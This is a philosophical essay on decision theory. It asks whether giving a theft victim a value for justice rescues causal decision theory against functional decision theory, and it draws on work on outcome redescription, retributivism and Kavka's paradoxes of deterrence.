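Proponents of FDT already place another restriction on test cases: the outcome may depend on what an agent would do, but not on how she reaches her decision. Arbital describes a contest that would be rigged in this way, in which a being called Upsilon puts the million in the box only for agents who take one box because that option comes first in the alphabet. The theft case meets the restriction, since the offender cares only whether the victim would punish him. But he would leave a CDT follower with a strong sense of justice alone just as readily as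 an FDT follower without one. The restriction therefore allows a defender of CDT to add a value for justice, and only the requirement that the agents have equal values rules this out.

The conclusion implies that CDT still advises the original victim not to punish, but it doesn't imply that this advice is bad.

### A utility function for every act

If changing the agent's values were a legitimate defence, no case could count against any decision theory. Take any decision problem and any act a that is open to the agent, and describe the outcomes in enough detail to record what she did. Let her utility be 1 in every outcome in which she did a, and 0 in every other. CDT's formula then gives:

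EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × 1 = 1

She does a in every outcome that could result if she does a, and the probabilities of those outcomes add up to 1. Every other act has an expected utility of 0. CDT therefore recommends a, whatever a is and whatever she believes.

The same proof works for evidential decision theory with P(o | a) in place of P(o | do(a)). FDT needs a little more care, because the victim can respond to a theft only if one happens. Give her a utility of 1 for letting a theft pass and 0 for anything else. If her procedure outputs "let it pass", the offender robs her with probability 0.95, so the expected utility is 0.95. If it outputs "punish", the expected utility is 0. FDT now recommends letting the theft pass, the opposite of its usual advice. (If the offender never made mistakes, a victim who wanted only to punish would never get the chance. Her utility would then have to attach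 to her procedure's answer instead of her act.)

Less contrived values can also change what a theory recommends. A standard counterexample to evidential decision theory, in Arbital's version, involves a parasite that makes people fonder of cats. A woman meets a cat that certainly doesn't carry it. Among people in her position, 20 percent of those who pet the cat already have the parasite, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. Following Arbital's figures, let being free of the parasite be worth 100 to her and petting the cat be worth 1. Evidential decision theory values petting at 80 + 1 = 81 and not petting at 90, so it recommends leaving the cat alone, even though petting it can't infect her. Now suppose that she adores cats and that petting one is worth 12. Petting is then valued at 92, still against 90 for not petting, so the theory recommends petting. Plenty of people adore cats,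 but this doesn't answer the counterexample, which was about someone who liked them moderately.

A follower of FDT could also change the utility function to avoid an unwelcome recommendation. Many people would count it against FDT that it recommends punishing a theft of 50 even at a cost of 899. But if the victim also has a mild horror of ruining herself, which lowers her utility by 2 if she punishes at that cost, the policy of punishing is worth 0.05 × (−951) = −47.55. This is slightly less than the −47.5 for letting thefts pass, so FDT recommends letting the theft pass. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another. The fact that FDT would have advised an agent with different tastes differently gives him no reason to withdraw the objection.

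Decision theorists often try not to say what people may want, so it is hard for a defender of CDT to reject the function with values 1 and 0 because nobody wants such a thing. Schwarz, in *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, assumes that a person may value wealth, benevolence, wisdom or even maximizing expected utility. He finds trouble with a desire not to maximize expected utility. If this is someone's only basic desire and she is certain of it, then arguably all her options always have the same expected utility. She therefore maximizes it whatever she does, and can never get what she wants. A desire to perform one particular act doesn't raise this difficulty.

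A sense of justice still differs from that function because it applies beyond the theft. Someone who wants wrongdoers to suffer will also have views about swindlers and corrupt judges, while the artificial function covers only one act in one case. The justice term may therefore describe a person much better, but CDT gains no support from recommending punishment to her, because for every theory and every act, some utility function leads the theory to recommend that act.

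### Raising the cost of punishment

A critic can let the defender keep the justice term and still rebuild the case around the victim's new values. Suppose the victim gains 8 from punishing a thief, and her direct loss from punishing rises from 5 to 13. Her total utility is then −50 − 13 + 8 = −55 if she punishes and −50 if she lets the theft pass. These totals match the original case, but they now include the value she places on justice. CDT again recommends letting the theft pass, and the offender can again predict this. If the justice term is instead a penalty of 8 for unpunished thefts, a theft that takes 42 gives the same totals, −42 − 13 = −55 for punishing and −42 − 8 = −50 for letting it pass.

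| Victim's values and the cost of punishing | CDT: punish or let it pass | FDT: punish or let it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses only, cost 5 | −55 or −50: lets it pass | −2.75 or −47.5: punishes |
| Bonus of 8, cost 5 | −47 or −50: punishes | −2.35 or −47.5: punishes |
| Bonus of 8, cost 13 | −55 or −50: lets it pass | −2.75 or −47.5: punishes |

CDT's figures are utilities after a theft, and FDT's are expected utilities for the whole encounter. Each row is a fixed-utility test, because both theories are applied to a victim with the same values. The defence replaces the case without a bonus with one that has a bonus and a cost of 5. The theories agree in that case, so it can't favour either of them. At a cost of 13 they disagree as before, and the CDT follower's loss from not being a punisher is now measured by everything she cares about, including justice.

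If the defender raises the bonus to 20, a cost of 25 restores the original figures. For any bonus b, a cost of b + 5 does the same.

A justice term that grew with the cost of punishing, and always exceeded it, would escape this treatment. But a victim with such a term would want to punish thieves whatever the cost, so her utility function would be hard to tell from one that simply favours the act of punishing. The defender could instead have the victim rank justice above any material loss, but the critic can then change the case so that punishing the thief leads to a greater injustice. Suppose that punishing this thief would occupy the only constable and let a worse criminal go free. A CDT follower who cares about justice above all else would let the thief go, and a thief who predicted this would rob her.

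Still, the restated cases become more far-fetched as the justice term grows. If justice is worth 5,000 to a victim, only a punishment that costs more than 5,000 will make her hesitate, and few victims of theft face one. The philosopher Ray Briggs argues in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that puzzle cases where decision rules disagree are rare in real life. Briggs holds that one can often handle them by changing other parts of the problem description, without settling which rule is correct. This is sensible advice for real cases, where the first description may have left out something important, but a hypothetical case has no further facts for a better description to capture.

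### Payoffs that already count fairness

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a similar escape from the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, readers have to imagine that neither prisoner cares about the other's sentence, which Yudkowsky calls fake. People have a sense of fairness, honour and sympathy, so they don't really prefer the outcome where they go free and their accomplice spends three years in prison to the one where both stay silent. The payoffs in the story then don't match their preferences, so for them it isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

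His solution is an opponent whose goals no human shares. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure, and humans can produce it only with the help of a paperclip maximizer. This imaginary agent cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe, and it wants the substance to make more. Each side can cooperate or defect by seizing an extra share, which destroys some of the substance. The two sides meet only once.

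| | Paperclip maximizer cooperates | Paperclip maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 0 lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the maximizer does, humans save a billion more people by defecting. Sympathy gives them no reason to cooperate, since nobody thinks two paperclips are worth a billion lives. Yet both sides would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected, so the dilemma is as hard as intended.

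A commenter named Robin, who writes as a teacher of game theory, replied that payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. He added that students misunderstand this however often their teachers say it. Yudkowsky answered that the usual example encourages the mistake because its payoffs look like amounts of money instead of utilities. Both agree that payoffs are utilities. The victim's −55 and −50 are payoffs in this sense, so a defender who adds 8 to one of them for justice is treating them as amounts of money.

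Another reader of *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* worked out which payoffs would restore the dilemma for players who care about each other. In Yudkowsky's basic version, each player gets a utility of 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Suppose each player gives her own gains a weight of two thirds and the other's a weight of one third. For the utilities to be 5 and 0 when only one player defects, the defector must gain 10 and the cooperator must lose 5. The defector's utility is then (2/3) × 10 − (1/3) × 5 = 5, and the cooperator's is (2/3) × (−5) + (1/3) × 10 = 0. Higher stakes thus restore the dilemma, just as a cost of 13 does for the victim.

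The method fails if both players weight all gains equally, because their utilities are then always equal and no stakes could give one of them 5 and the other 0. Schwarz's Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, so no choice of prison terms could create a prisoner's dilemma between two people like her. A sense of justice does not make the theft victim want what the offender wants, so it does not rule out recreating her original problem with different stakes.

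One reader suggested another way to avoid the dilemma, in which the two sides would wire bombs to their shares of the substance and exchange detonators. In the same discussion, Allan Crossman replied that philosophers don't normally allow such solutions, because Yudkowsky could restate the example to exclude them and make everyone face the real dilemma.

The theft case can also have a "true" version, in which nobody wishes to punish the offender. Suppose a fox takes hens only from farmers it senses would not hunt it down afterwards. Hunting it costs the farmer 5 and brings back no hens, and the other figures are as before. A fox does nothing wrong by taking hens, so a value for justice gives the farmer no reason to hunt it. Under CDT, she should stay at home, and the fox, sensing this, will take her hens.

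### Whether a purely selfish victim is too strange to judge

A defender might reply that the victim in the original case is so unlike a real person that nobody should trust their intuitions about what she ought to do. Yudkowsky supports this when he says that ordinary people cannot pretend to be selfish, and compares asking them to do so to telling a jury to ignore what it knows about the outcome. Readers who feel that the victim should punish the thief may be drawing on their own sense of justice, which the case told them to leave out. Without it, CDT's advice might seem reasonable.

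This is a good answer to anyone who rejects CDT simply because letting a thief go feels wrong. But it doesn't answer the fixed-utility argument, because none of that argument's premises is an intuition about what the victim should do. The complaint that punishers do better doesn't depend on such an intuition either. And the victim in the restated case has a sense of justice worth 8, so readers don't have to imagine someone without one.

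Not every case of this kind needs an inhuman agent. *Decision Theories* describes a writer and an illustrator who have agreed on a compromise about how a scene should look. The writer could secretly change the dialogue to suit his own idea, and the illustrator could draw the scene to suit hers. If both do, the scene will confuse readers. Each prefers their own idea to the compromise, the compromise to a confusing scene, and a confusing scene to the other's idea. These preferences make the case a prisoner's dilemma, and they are recognizably human, since people can be quite ruthless about matters of taste.

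It is harder to learn anything by asking real people to imagine being selfish. Arbital recounts how Douglas Hofstadter asked twenty friends to play a large prisoner's dilemma by post as though they were entirely selfish. Two of the first seven to answer cooperated anyway. They may have been unable to put fairness aside, or they may have reasoned that friends as bright as themselves would reach the same answer, and their choice to cooperate doesn't show which.

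The victim is so unusual because deterrence, reputation and anger would otherwise also favour punishment. Excluding them isolates what one contributor to *Realworld Newcomblike Problems*, an online discussion, calls the "acausal" core of such cases. The contributor accepts that real punishments deter people and that their supporters often defend them on those grounds, but maintains that these cases also have an acausal core, which Newcomb's problem isolates.

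Schwarz raises a different doubt about stipulated payoffs. He argues that people's preferences over single events, such as receiving a sum of money, are generally ill-defined, though decision theorists often assume they are definite. What someone wants from one event may depend on what happens before and after it. He allows that the assumption is somewhat plausible for money, since a person might always prefer $10 to $5, other things being equal. The original victim's gains and losses are like sums of money in this respect, but her justice term may not be. Punishing a thief could be worth 8 to her if he has never been punished for his crimes and nothing if he has just come out of prison.

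### A victim who valued justice all along

Premise 3 is false if the victim valued justice from the start, because adding the term would then correct an incomplete description of what the victim values. A commenter called Perplexed makes this reply under *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*. Perplexed argues that if people in a prisoner's dilemma don't like to betray their friends, the standard payoffs are wrong for them, because their real utility functions would include "a hefty penalty for being a rat".

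The reply is right about real victims who care about justice, because adding a value that someone already has is not cheating. But then the original case was never about these victims, so CDT's good advice to them doesn't change its advice in that case. As the restated case shows, these victims can also meet a thief who is too costly to punish.

An agent's behaviour may not show whether a value is really her own. The essay above Perplexed's comment discusses a version of Parfit's Hitchhiker in which the rescue costs only a cent, and the traveller pays. She may pay because she wants her rescuer to have the cent, or she may care only about herself but have a decision theory that leads her to pay. Both hypotheses explain the payment, but the essay prefers the second because it doesn't assume that she values a stranger's gain for its own sake. Likewise, a single act of punishment wouldn't show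 whether a victim resembled Cora, who cares about justice, or Paula, who follows the policy with the best expected payoff.

Perplexed also defines utility as whatever a person's decisions maximize, which makes the reply too easy. Anyone who punished a thief at a cost of 5 would prove that punishing was worth more than 5 to her, and some utility function would fit whatever she did. Premise 1 would fail too, because we would infer her values from her act instead of using them to work out what she should do. CDT would be safe from counterexamples, but no one could use it to decide what to do. A victim needs to know what she wants before she decides whether to punish, and under this definition her utilities can be determined only from her decision.

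### What remains of the defence

A defender of CDT can accept every premise and still not be persuaded. In the restated case, CDT advises the victim to take −50 instead of −55, and CDT's defenders think this is good advice even if she wishes she were the kind of person who punishes. They may add that counting justice makes FDT look worse. If −55 already includes everything the victim values, FDT advises her to choose an outcome she considers worse overall, when nothing can undo the theft.

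The fixed-utility argument can't rebut this position, because it doesn't show that declining to punish is a mistake. But defenders who take this position don't need the justice term, since CDT needs no rescue if its advice to the original victim is right. If that advice is wrong, CDT still gives it to her, even if it gives good advice to someone with a different utility function.

The argument therefore refutes only one of the three claims that the proposal could support, the claim that a value for justice vindicates CDT. It has no bearing on whether people value justice. It also doesn't refute Schwarz's claim about design, since a designer has to choose her agent's values and changes nobody's values by doing so. She may also fit those values to the situation, as long as she has judged the situation correctly. If she expects punishing thieves to cost up to 10, she can give her agent a justice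 term of 12. A thief whose punishment would cost 17 is a problem only if the agent is likely to meet one.

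## When a value for justice is really the agent's own

The charge of cheating fails if the victim valued justice all along, but her response to a single theft won't show whether she did. A critic and a defender of CDT may therefore agree about the theory but disagree about what she valued.

Part of the difficulty is outcome individuation, which means deciding, before assigning utilities, which differences between two situations make them different outcomes. Suppose a storm destroys 50 worth of a woman's property, or a thief takes the same amount and goes unpunished. Her material payoff is −50 either way. If outcomes consist only of gains and losses, these are the same outcome, so no utility function can rank one below the other, however much she hates injustice.

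### A treat, two children and a coin

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) gives a well-known example. A mother has one treat, which she can give to her daughter Abbie, give to her son Ben, or award by tossing a fair coin. She would rather give it to Ben than to Abbie, but would rather toss the coin than do either. Suppose the outcome where Abbie gets the treat is worth 10 to her, and the outcome where Ben gets it is worth 11. Tossing the coin then has an expected utility of 10.5, so she ought to give the treat to Ben. Other numbers don't help, because the average of two numbers is never greater than both of them. The mother seems to violate expected utility theory, yet her preferences are sensible.

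The violation disappears once the outcomes record how the child got the treat. Suppose a fair procedure is worth 2 to her.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility without fairness | Expected utility with fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abbie | Abbie gets it | Abbie gets it | 10 | 10 |
| Give it to Ben | Ben gets it | Ben gets it | 11 | 11 |
| Toss the coin | Abbie gets it | Ben gets it | 10.5 | 12.5 |

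Any value for fairness above 0.5 produces the ranking she actually has. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* advises readers to treat every apparent counterexample this way at first, by checking whether the outcomes include everything that matters to the agent.

The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar problem about society in 1967. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, presents it with one kidney and two patients, each of whom has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. If society's utility is the sum of theirs, giving the kidney to either patient yields 1. Tossing a coin yields 0.5 + 0.5, which is also 1, so by this measure the coin toss is no better. The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness explains what the sum leaves out. Its principle, according to *Treating Broome Fairly*, is to treat equal claims equally. The kidney can't usefully be divided,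 but a coin toss gives two patients with equal claims an equal chance of getting it.

Machina's story gives the mother's preferences and leaves her utilities open, so a theorist may look for utilities that fit. Her concern for fairness also explains why anyone would have those preferences. In the costly punishment case, the victim's utilities are given and the question is what she should do. A defender of CDT who wants to add justice to those utilities therefore needs some evidence that she values justice, other than the fact that the change would make CDT recommend punishing.

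### Limits on redescription

If any difference may count, a theorist can divide outcomes finely enough to excuse whatever someone does. Broome illustrates this with the case of Maurice, which Mamou (2018) discusses in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he chooses mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences are circular, which breaks the rule that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c must prefer a to c.

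Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Staying at home then counts as two outcomes, and he can rank all four consistently, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering. Broome worries that splitting outcomes this way would excuse all circular preferences, so the rule against them would forbid nothing. The utility functions that make CDT recommend any act one likes raise the same problem.

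Broome responds by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considers letting theorists distinguish outcomes freely but requiring people to be indifferent between outcomes when no difference between them justifies a preference. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he argues that anyone who rejects every limit of this kind must accept that rationality permits any pattern of practical preferences.

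Under Broome's rule, the victim's utility function can include a term for justice only if it is rational to care about the difference between two outcomes that leave her equally poor, where the thief has suffered for the theft in only one. Her anger is not enough to justify the term, however strong it is. One must therefore decide whether retribution is worth wanting before one can describe her preferences.

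Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects Broome's rule because people can have preferences that they ought not to have. Someone with an irrational preference for one outcome would choose it and even pay for it. Broome's rule implies that she violates expected utility theory, although her choice fits her desires exactly. Schwarz would say that she chooses well in light of an irrational desire. This seems the better description of a vengeful victim. If she spends 5 to make a thief suffer because she wants him to suffer, she has that desire even if a moral philosopher could show her that it is a bad one.

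Without any rule, however, a defender could invent a preference whenever CDT needed one. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examined how well redescription handles three major groups of counterexamples, and Schwarz reports their complaint that it is ad hoc and unsystematic. He replies that theorists can be systematic by letting an outcome include everything that would be the case if the agent chose the act. Such an outcome includes everything the victim cares about, but it doesn't show which parts those are. Filipović (2024), in *Normative decision theory and reindividuation of the outcomes*, reviews the main attempts to limit redescription and concludes that they are either too permissive or unjustified.

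The philosopher James Dreier proposed asking the agent what he cares about. If Maurice cares that home was the alternative to the mountain, the finer description is his own. If he never noticed that his preferences form a circle, or noticed and didn't care, they are irrational. To find out, Dreier would have him imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home with Rome as the alternative. Mamou objects that this comparison can mislead. His character Mauricette has the same circle of preferences, but only because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing, so she may well prefer the mountain in Dreier's comparison and fail his test, though her reasons are as good as Maurice's. Mamou allows that answers to such questions may still be evidence. Several varied questions would provide better evidence than one.

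### Choices and goals

Many economists define preferences in terms of choices, and so avoid asking what people care about. On this theory, as Schwarz describes it in *Objects of revealed preference*, someone prefers X to Y if she is disposed to choose X when Y is available. If her dispositions are consistent enough, a utility function represents them, and according to the theory, that is her true utility function.

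On this reading, as under Perplexed's definition of utility, the fact that a victim punishes means that she prefers to punish. Nobody could follow advice to choose an outcome she likes less, because choosing it would show that she liked it more. It is therefore impossible to state a counterexample of this kind.

But this protection depends on how the theorist describes her options. If he describes them only as sums of money, the victim takes the larger sum in every other choice, but after a theft she takes −55 when she could have −50. No utility function over sums of money fits both patterns, so she counts as inconsistent and her case does not help CDT. To make her consistent, the theorist must add the thief's fate to the description, and it is hard to see why he should stop there. Schwarz notes that someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana may like apples better, but she may also want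 to leave the banana for him, or prefer whatever is on the left. If the descriptions included every such detail, the same option would never appear in two different choices, and the theorist could no longer infer a utility function from her choices.

Economists usually solve this problem by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods. The assumption helps them derive laws of supply and demand, but it rules out a value for justice. Schwarz calls such restrictions "localism" in *Localism in decision theory*, and he thinks that most famous counterexamples to expected utility theory refute only the localist version. He discusses the philosopher Lara Buchak's objection that without localism the theory hardly constrains choice. Schwarz accepts that an unrestricted theory may permit any behaviour if we ignore the agent's beliefs and desires. But it still constrains what she may do given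 those beliefs and desires, and he thinks this is the kind of constraint a theory of rational choice should provide.

Philosophers more often take a utility function to represent goals that an agent has before she chooses and that help explain her choice. Dietrich and List, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office for a café because he wants coffee and believes that only the café has any. "She punished him because she wanted him to suffer" is the same kind of explanation, and it may be false. She may have punished him because she expected him to come back, or because she follows FDT. The defender's claim that she values justice is therefore factual, and evidence from outside the theft case bears on it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that it is safe to assume players in the world chess championship want to win, even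 though any moves they made would fit some set of desires.

Guala takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes, and he rejects the choice between treating them as behaviour and treating them as mental states. We might then learn whether the victim values justice by asking how her readiness to punish would change with her beliefs about the thief. If she would relent on learning that he took her coat by mistake, that suggests she cares about wrongdoing, whereas relenting because he never tried to predict her response would suggest she was following a policy.

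### Punishing without wanting to

Some people punish because they think they should, even though they would much rather not. The economist Amartya Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools* allows for such people by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone feel ill, her concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture makes her better off. If hearing about it leaves her no worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, her concern is a commitment. Sen held that commitment can lead people to choose what they don't prefer, so he denied that choices always reveal preferences.

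Two victims could punish the same thief for these two kinds of reason. One can't rest until he has suffered, while the other would happily forget him but believes that wrongs call for punishment. On Sen's account, the second victim need not prefer punishing, so a theory based only on her preferences would recommend saving the 5. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, by contrast, utility covers everything that motivates an agent, including her sense of duty. Someone who gets up early because she has to, despite a strong desire to stay in bed, assigns more utility to getting up. In this broad sense, both victims' utilities include a term for justice, and CDT recommends that each victim punish if her term is greater than 5.

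The broad sense suits a defender of CDT, but it can include too much. Schwarz says that localism wrongly excludes some desires, such as a desire to do what one would like everyone to do. Someone could also have a strong desire to act on whichever policy has the best expected payoff. If Paula had this desire, CDT would recommend that she punish, and that she do nearly everything else FDT recommends. This would not show that she values justice, because a value for justice has to concern wrongdoers and what they deserve. Her desire concerns policies, and she would be equally happy to let thieves go if that were the better policy.

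### Retributivism

Many people have a moral view with just this content. Retributivism holds that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to their wrongs, and that it is good in itself for a legitimate punisher to give it to them. It also forbids intentionally punishing the innocent, or punishing the guilty more than they deserve, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) explains.

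The main argument for valuing justice in itself rests on cases in which punishment could achieve nothing else. In one based on the work of Michael Moore, illness has left a rapist unable to rape again, and he has enough money to live without crime. He regularly visits a prison, where someone films him in prison clothes so that everyone believes he is serving a sentence. He spends the rest of his time relaxing on a tropical island. The public is as safe as if he were in prison, and other criminals are just as deterred. Many people still think there is some reason to punish him. If they are right, the reason can't be deterrence or public safety.

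Critics doubt that this intuition can be trusted, because it may only express what Nietzsche called *ressentiment*, a mixture of feelings that by Moore's own account includes fear, cruelty, envy and self-loathing. Such feelings would be poor evidence that the man's suffering is good. The Encyclopedia concludes that retributivists need to connect the intuition to other deeply held moral principles. This is a serious objection to the truth of retributivism, but a person can sincerely hold a false moral view, and her utility function represents what she wants whether or not she is right to want it.

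Decision theory gives no grounds for correcting her either. Kahan's *The Theory of Value Dilemma* makes a similar argument about the economics of criminal law. It compares a woman who kills the man who sexually abused her child with a racist who kills a black man for dating a white woman. Economists can't work out how much to spend on deterring each kind of killing until they know how bad people think it is. Kahan argues that since deterrence theory takes these judgments from people's moral intuitions, it can't show that the intuitions are mistaken. CDT and FDT also take an agent's values from outside the theory. Someone who became a retributivist after reading about war crimes, and has never heard of CDT, didn't adopt the view to save CDT.

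Yet a retributivist might not punish the thief. She may think that punishment is a matter for a court and that a private victim should not impose it. She would also object to excessive punishment, such as taking 500 from a man who cost her 50, even if taking 30 seemed fair to her. On a weaker view, negative retributivism, wrongdoers merely lose their right not to suffer a proportionate punishment, and the reasons for punishing them must come from benefits such as deterrence. The theft case excludes all such benefits, so a victim who holds this view thinks she may punish the thief but has no reason to.

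### Tests of a real value

A defender of CDT who says the victim values justice should be able to say what else that value leads her to want. Suppose a thief takes 50 from a stranger whom she will never meet, and she can have him punished at a cost of 5 to herself. If she values justice, she should find this appealing, although she may reasonably care more about wrongs to herself and her friends. If she has no interest in punishing him, she probably wants revenge in her own case. Robert Nozick distinguished revenge from retribution partly on the ground that revenge is personal. Donald, who would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit to her, would be unlikely to pay to punish another man's blackmailer. His pride may be real, and CDT can take it into account, but it is not evidence that he cares about justice.

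She should also want wrongdoers punished when this could deter nobody. The costly punishment case is not a proper test of this. Punishing there comes too late to prevent anything, but Paula punishes too, so a proper test must also remove the offender's prediction. Imagine a thief who robs people without trying to predict how they will respond. He is now too ill to steal again, and nobody will ever hear what happens to him. Cora would still punish him, but Paula would not.

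Asking a victim what she would do in such a case is better than asking why she punishes. Kahan cites research in which people's beliefs about whether the death penalty deters murder followed their views on whether murderers morally deserve it. Someone who values punishment for its own sake may therefore sincerely say she supports it because it prevents crime. Experiments that separate the two motives are better evidence than her own explanation.

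If Cora really values justice, she should also trade it against other things she wants at a fairly steady rate. If an unpunished theft is as bad for her as losing 8, she should give up as much as 8 to punish a thief, and as much as 4 for an even chance of doing so. An attempt that requires giving up 5 is worth making only if its chance of success is above 62.5 percent. Real people are less exact, but someone is acting more on a mood than a value if she would give up 8 on Monday and nothing on Tuesday to punish the same thief for the same theft.

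The rate may still vary with anything that bears on justice, such as how serious the theft was or whether the thief has already been to prison. But it should not vary with how well the thief reads people. Cora's penalty would have to vary in this way for her to match Paula's choices, and a victim whose "sense of justice" did so would be following a policy rather than acting on a value for justice.

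Blackmail shows how demanding this test can be. To refuse in the $1,000,000 case, Donald must value his pride at more than $999,000. If he would accept an insult elsewhere for $500, it is hard to believe that he is refusing out of pride here. Some sincere people also fail the test because they would not trade justice for any amount of money. They value justice, but a justice term of 8, or of any other fixed size, misdescribes how they value it.

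A final question is whether the victim would keep the value after thinking about it. She might consider where her wish to punish comes from, what she has lost because of it, and whether she would approve of it in someone else. If she decided that she was only envious of the thief and lost interest in punishing him, a defender of CDT could hardly claim that she has a considered sense of justice. Learning that the wish protects her from thieves need not weaken it, just as parents can learn why evolution favours parental love without loving their children less.

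But passing or failing this kind of scrutiny need not change how strongly a value motivates someone. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person in an abusive relationship whose partner has manipulated her into wanting to please him. A healthy, self-respecting person would not have this desire, but it moves her, so it belongs in her utility function. The same is true of a victim's wish to see the thief suffer, even if she is ashamed of it and can't get rid of it. As long as satisfying the wish is worth more than 5 to her, all things considered, she should punish him according to CDT.

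## Choosing in advance to acquire a value for justice

A desire belongs in a person's utility function however she acquired it, even if she did so on purpose. Suppose that the victim in the costly punishment case still cares only about her own gains and losses, and hears of a course in moral education. Anyone who takes it comes to believe that thieves deserve punishment, and from then on an unpunished theft is as bad for her as losing a further 8. The victim can use CDT and her current values to decide whether to enrol.

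### Before and after the reading

If she takes the course before the offender reads her, he will be reading someone like Cora, for whom punishing a theft is worth −55 and letting it pass −58. He recognises this 95 percent of the time and leaves her alone. Her expected material payoff is then −2.75, compared with −47.5 if she doesn't take the course. The course causes this difference, so CDT recommends enrolling as long as the course itself takes less than 44.75 from her payoff.

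Her later self would agree that enrolling was a good idea, since her expected utility by the new values is also −2.75. The old and new values conflict only if the offender misreads her and steals. Her old values then favour saving the 5, while her new ones favour spending it on punishment. CDT uses the utilities she has when she acts, so it recommends punishing, even though this is irrational by the values that led her to enrol.

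Now suppose that the offender made his prediction about her yesterday and the course starts today. Enrolling can't change his prediction and would only lead her to spend another 5 on punishing him if he steals, so under CDT she should refuse even a free place. This holds even if he based his prediction on whether she would enrol, in which case victims who would enrol expect −2.75 and victims who would refuse expect −47.5. This is the same problem as in the costly punishment case, with enrolling in place of punishing.

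The timing also affects which values she should want. Suppose that one offender read her on Monday, without knowing about the course, and another will read her on Wednesday. She can take the course on Tuesday. It is worth 44.75 to her against Wednesday's offender. But it would also make her spend 5 on punishing Monday's offender if he steals, which he will do with probability 0.95. That is an expected loss of 4.75, so the course is worth 40 overall. A course that made her resent only thieves who read their victims after Tuesday would be worth the full 44.75. A selfish follower of CDT who could design her own values would prefer this odd resentment to an ordinary sense of justice, though she might accept the ordinary one if it were the only option.

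### Promises, machines and other theories

She could get the same protection without changing what she wants. She could promise to punish thieves and leave 20 with a notary, who keeps the money if she breaks her word. After a theft, punishing would leave her at −55 and doing nothing at −70. She could also install a machine that punishes thieves automatically, at the same cost of 5 to her. Or she could keep her values and switch from CDT to FDT, if she has some way to do so.

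| Arrangement made before the reading | Why the thief suffers | What she would pay after a theft to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise backed by a deposit of 20 | She wants her deposit back | Up to 5 |
| Automatic machine | The machine punishes him | Up to 5 |
| Value for justice worth 8 | She prefers −55 to −58 | Nothing |
| Following FDT | Punishing is the better policy | Nothing |

The last column matters because an offender who can read her may also foresee what she would undo. If the machine has an off switch, he can predict that she will use it. A promise or a machine therefore protects her only if she can't revoke it. She would not want to revoke a value for justice. If someone offered to remove it just after a theft, she would expect to let the thief go once it was gone. She now values that outcome at −58, so she would give up as much as 3 to keep her value for justice. The machine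 does have advantages, since it punishes however much that harms her and does not change how she treats anyone else.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka also groups altered selves with machines in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Theorists of conflict had suggested that someone whose threats nobody believes could hand the punishment to an automatic device or to people known to be eager to inflict it. Kavka added the person's own future self, changed to be willing to retaliate.

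### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka's main example is nuclear deterrence. A nation can prevent an attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. But retaliating would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka assumes that the intention would very likely deter the attack, that retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack or less, and that there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. He also assumes that when an enormous amount is at stake, one morally should perform the most useful act, provided that the alternative would probably lead to serious injustice and the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

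Forming an intention can therefore be right even though acting on it would be wrong. An intention to punish can deter the offence, in which case there is never any occasion to punish. People usually judge an intention by the act it aims at, which leaves out this effect.

Kavka argues that a good and rational agent nevertheless can't form the intention to retaliate. Because she is good, she treats conclusive moral reasons as conclusive for her, and because she is rational, her intentions fit her view of the reasons. She can vow to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention. To succeed, she has to start some process, such as re-education, that she hopes will change her values. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. She could try to become irrational instead, but Kavka thinks this is less likely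 to work than changing her moral beliefs.

Kavka's third paradox is therefore that it can be right for a good person to corrupt herself. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, because a justified sacrifice would preserve that integrity. Kavka replies that people can lose their virtue without doing anything wrong, by starting a process that they expect to make them worse. He also considers the objection that bluffing would be easier. He answers that an agent can bluff and try to change at the same time, and that when a disaster is at stake, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

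Punishing a thief need not be wrong, so learning to care about justice need not corrupt the theft victim. Her problem is only one of rationality. While she cares only about her own gains and losses, she knows she would have no reason to punish, so she can't sincerely intend to. This is why it is worth paying for the course that teaches her to care about justice, even though resolving to punish would be free.

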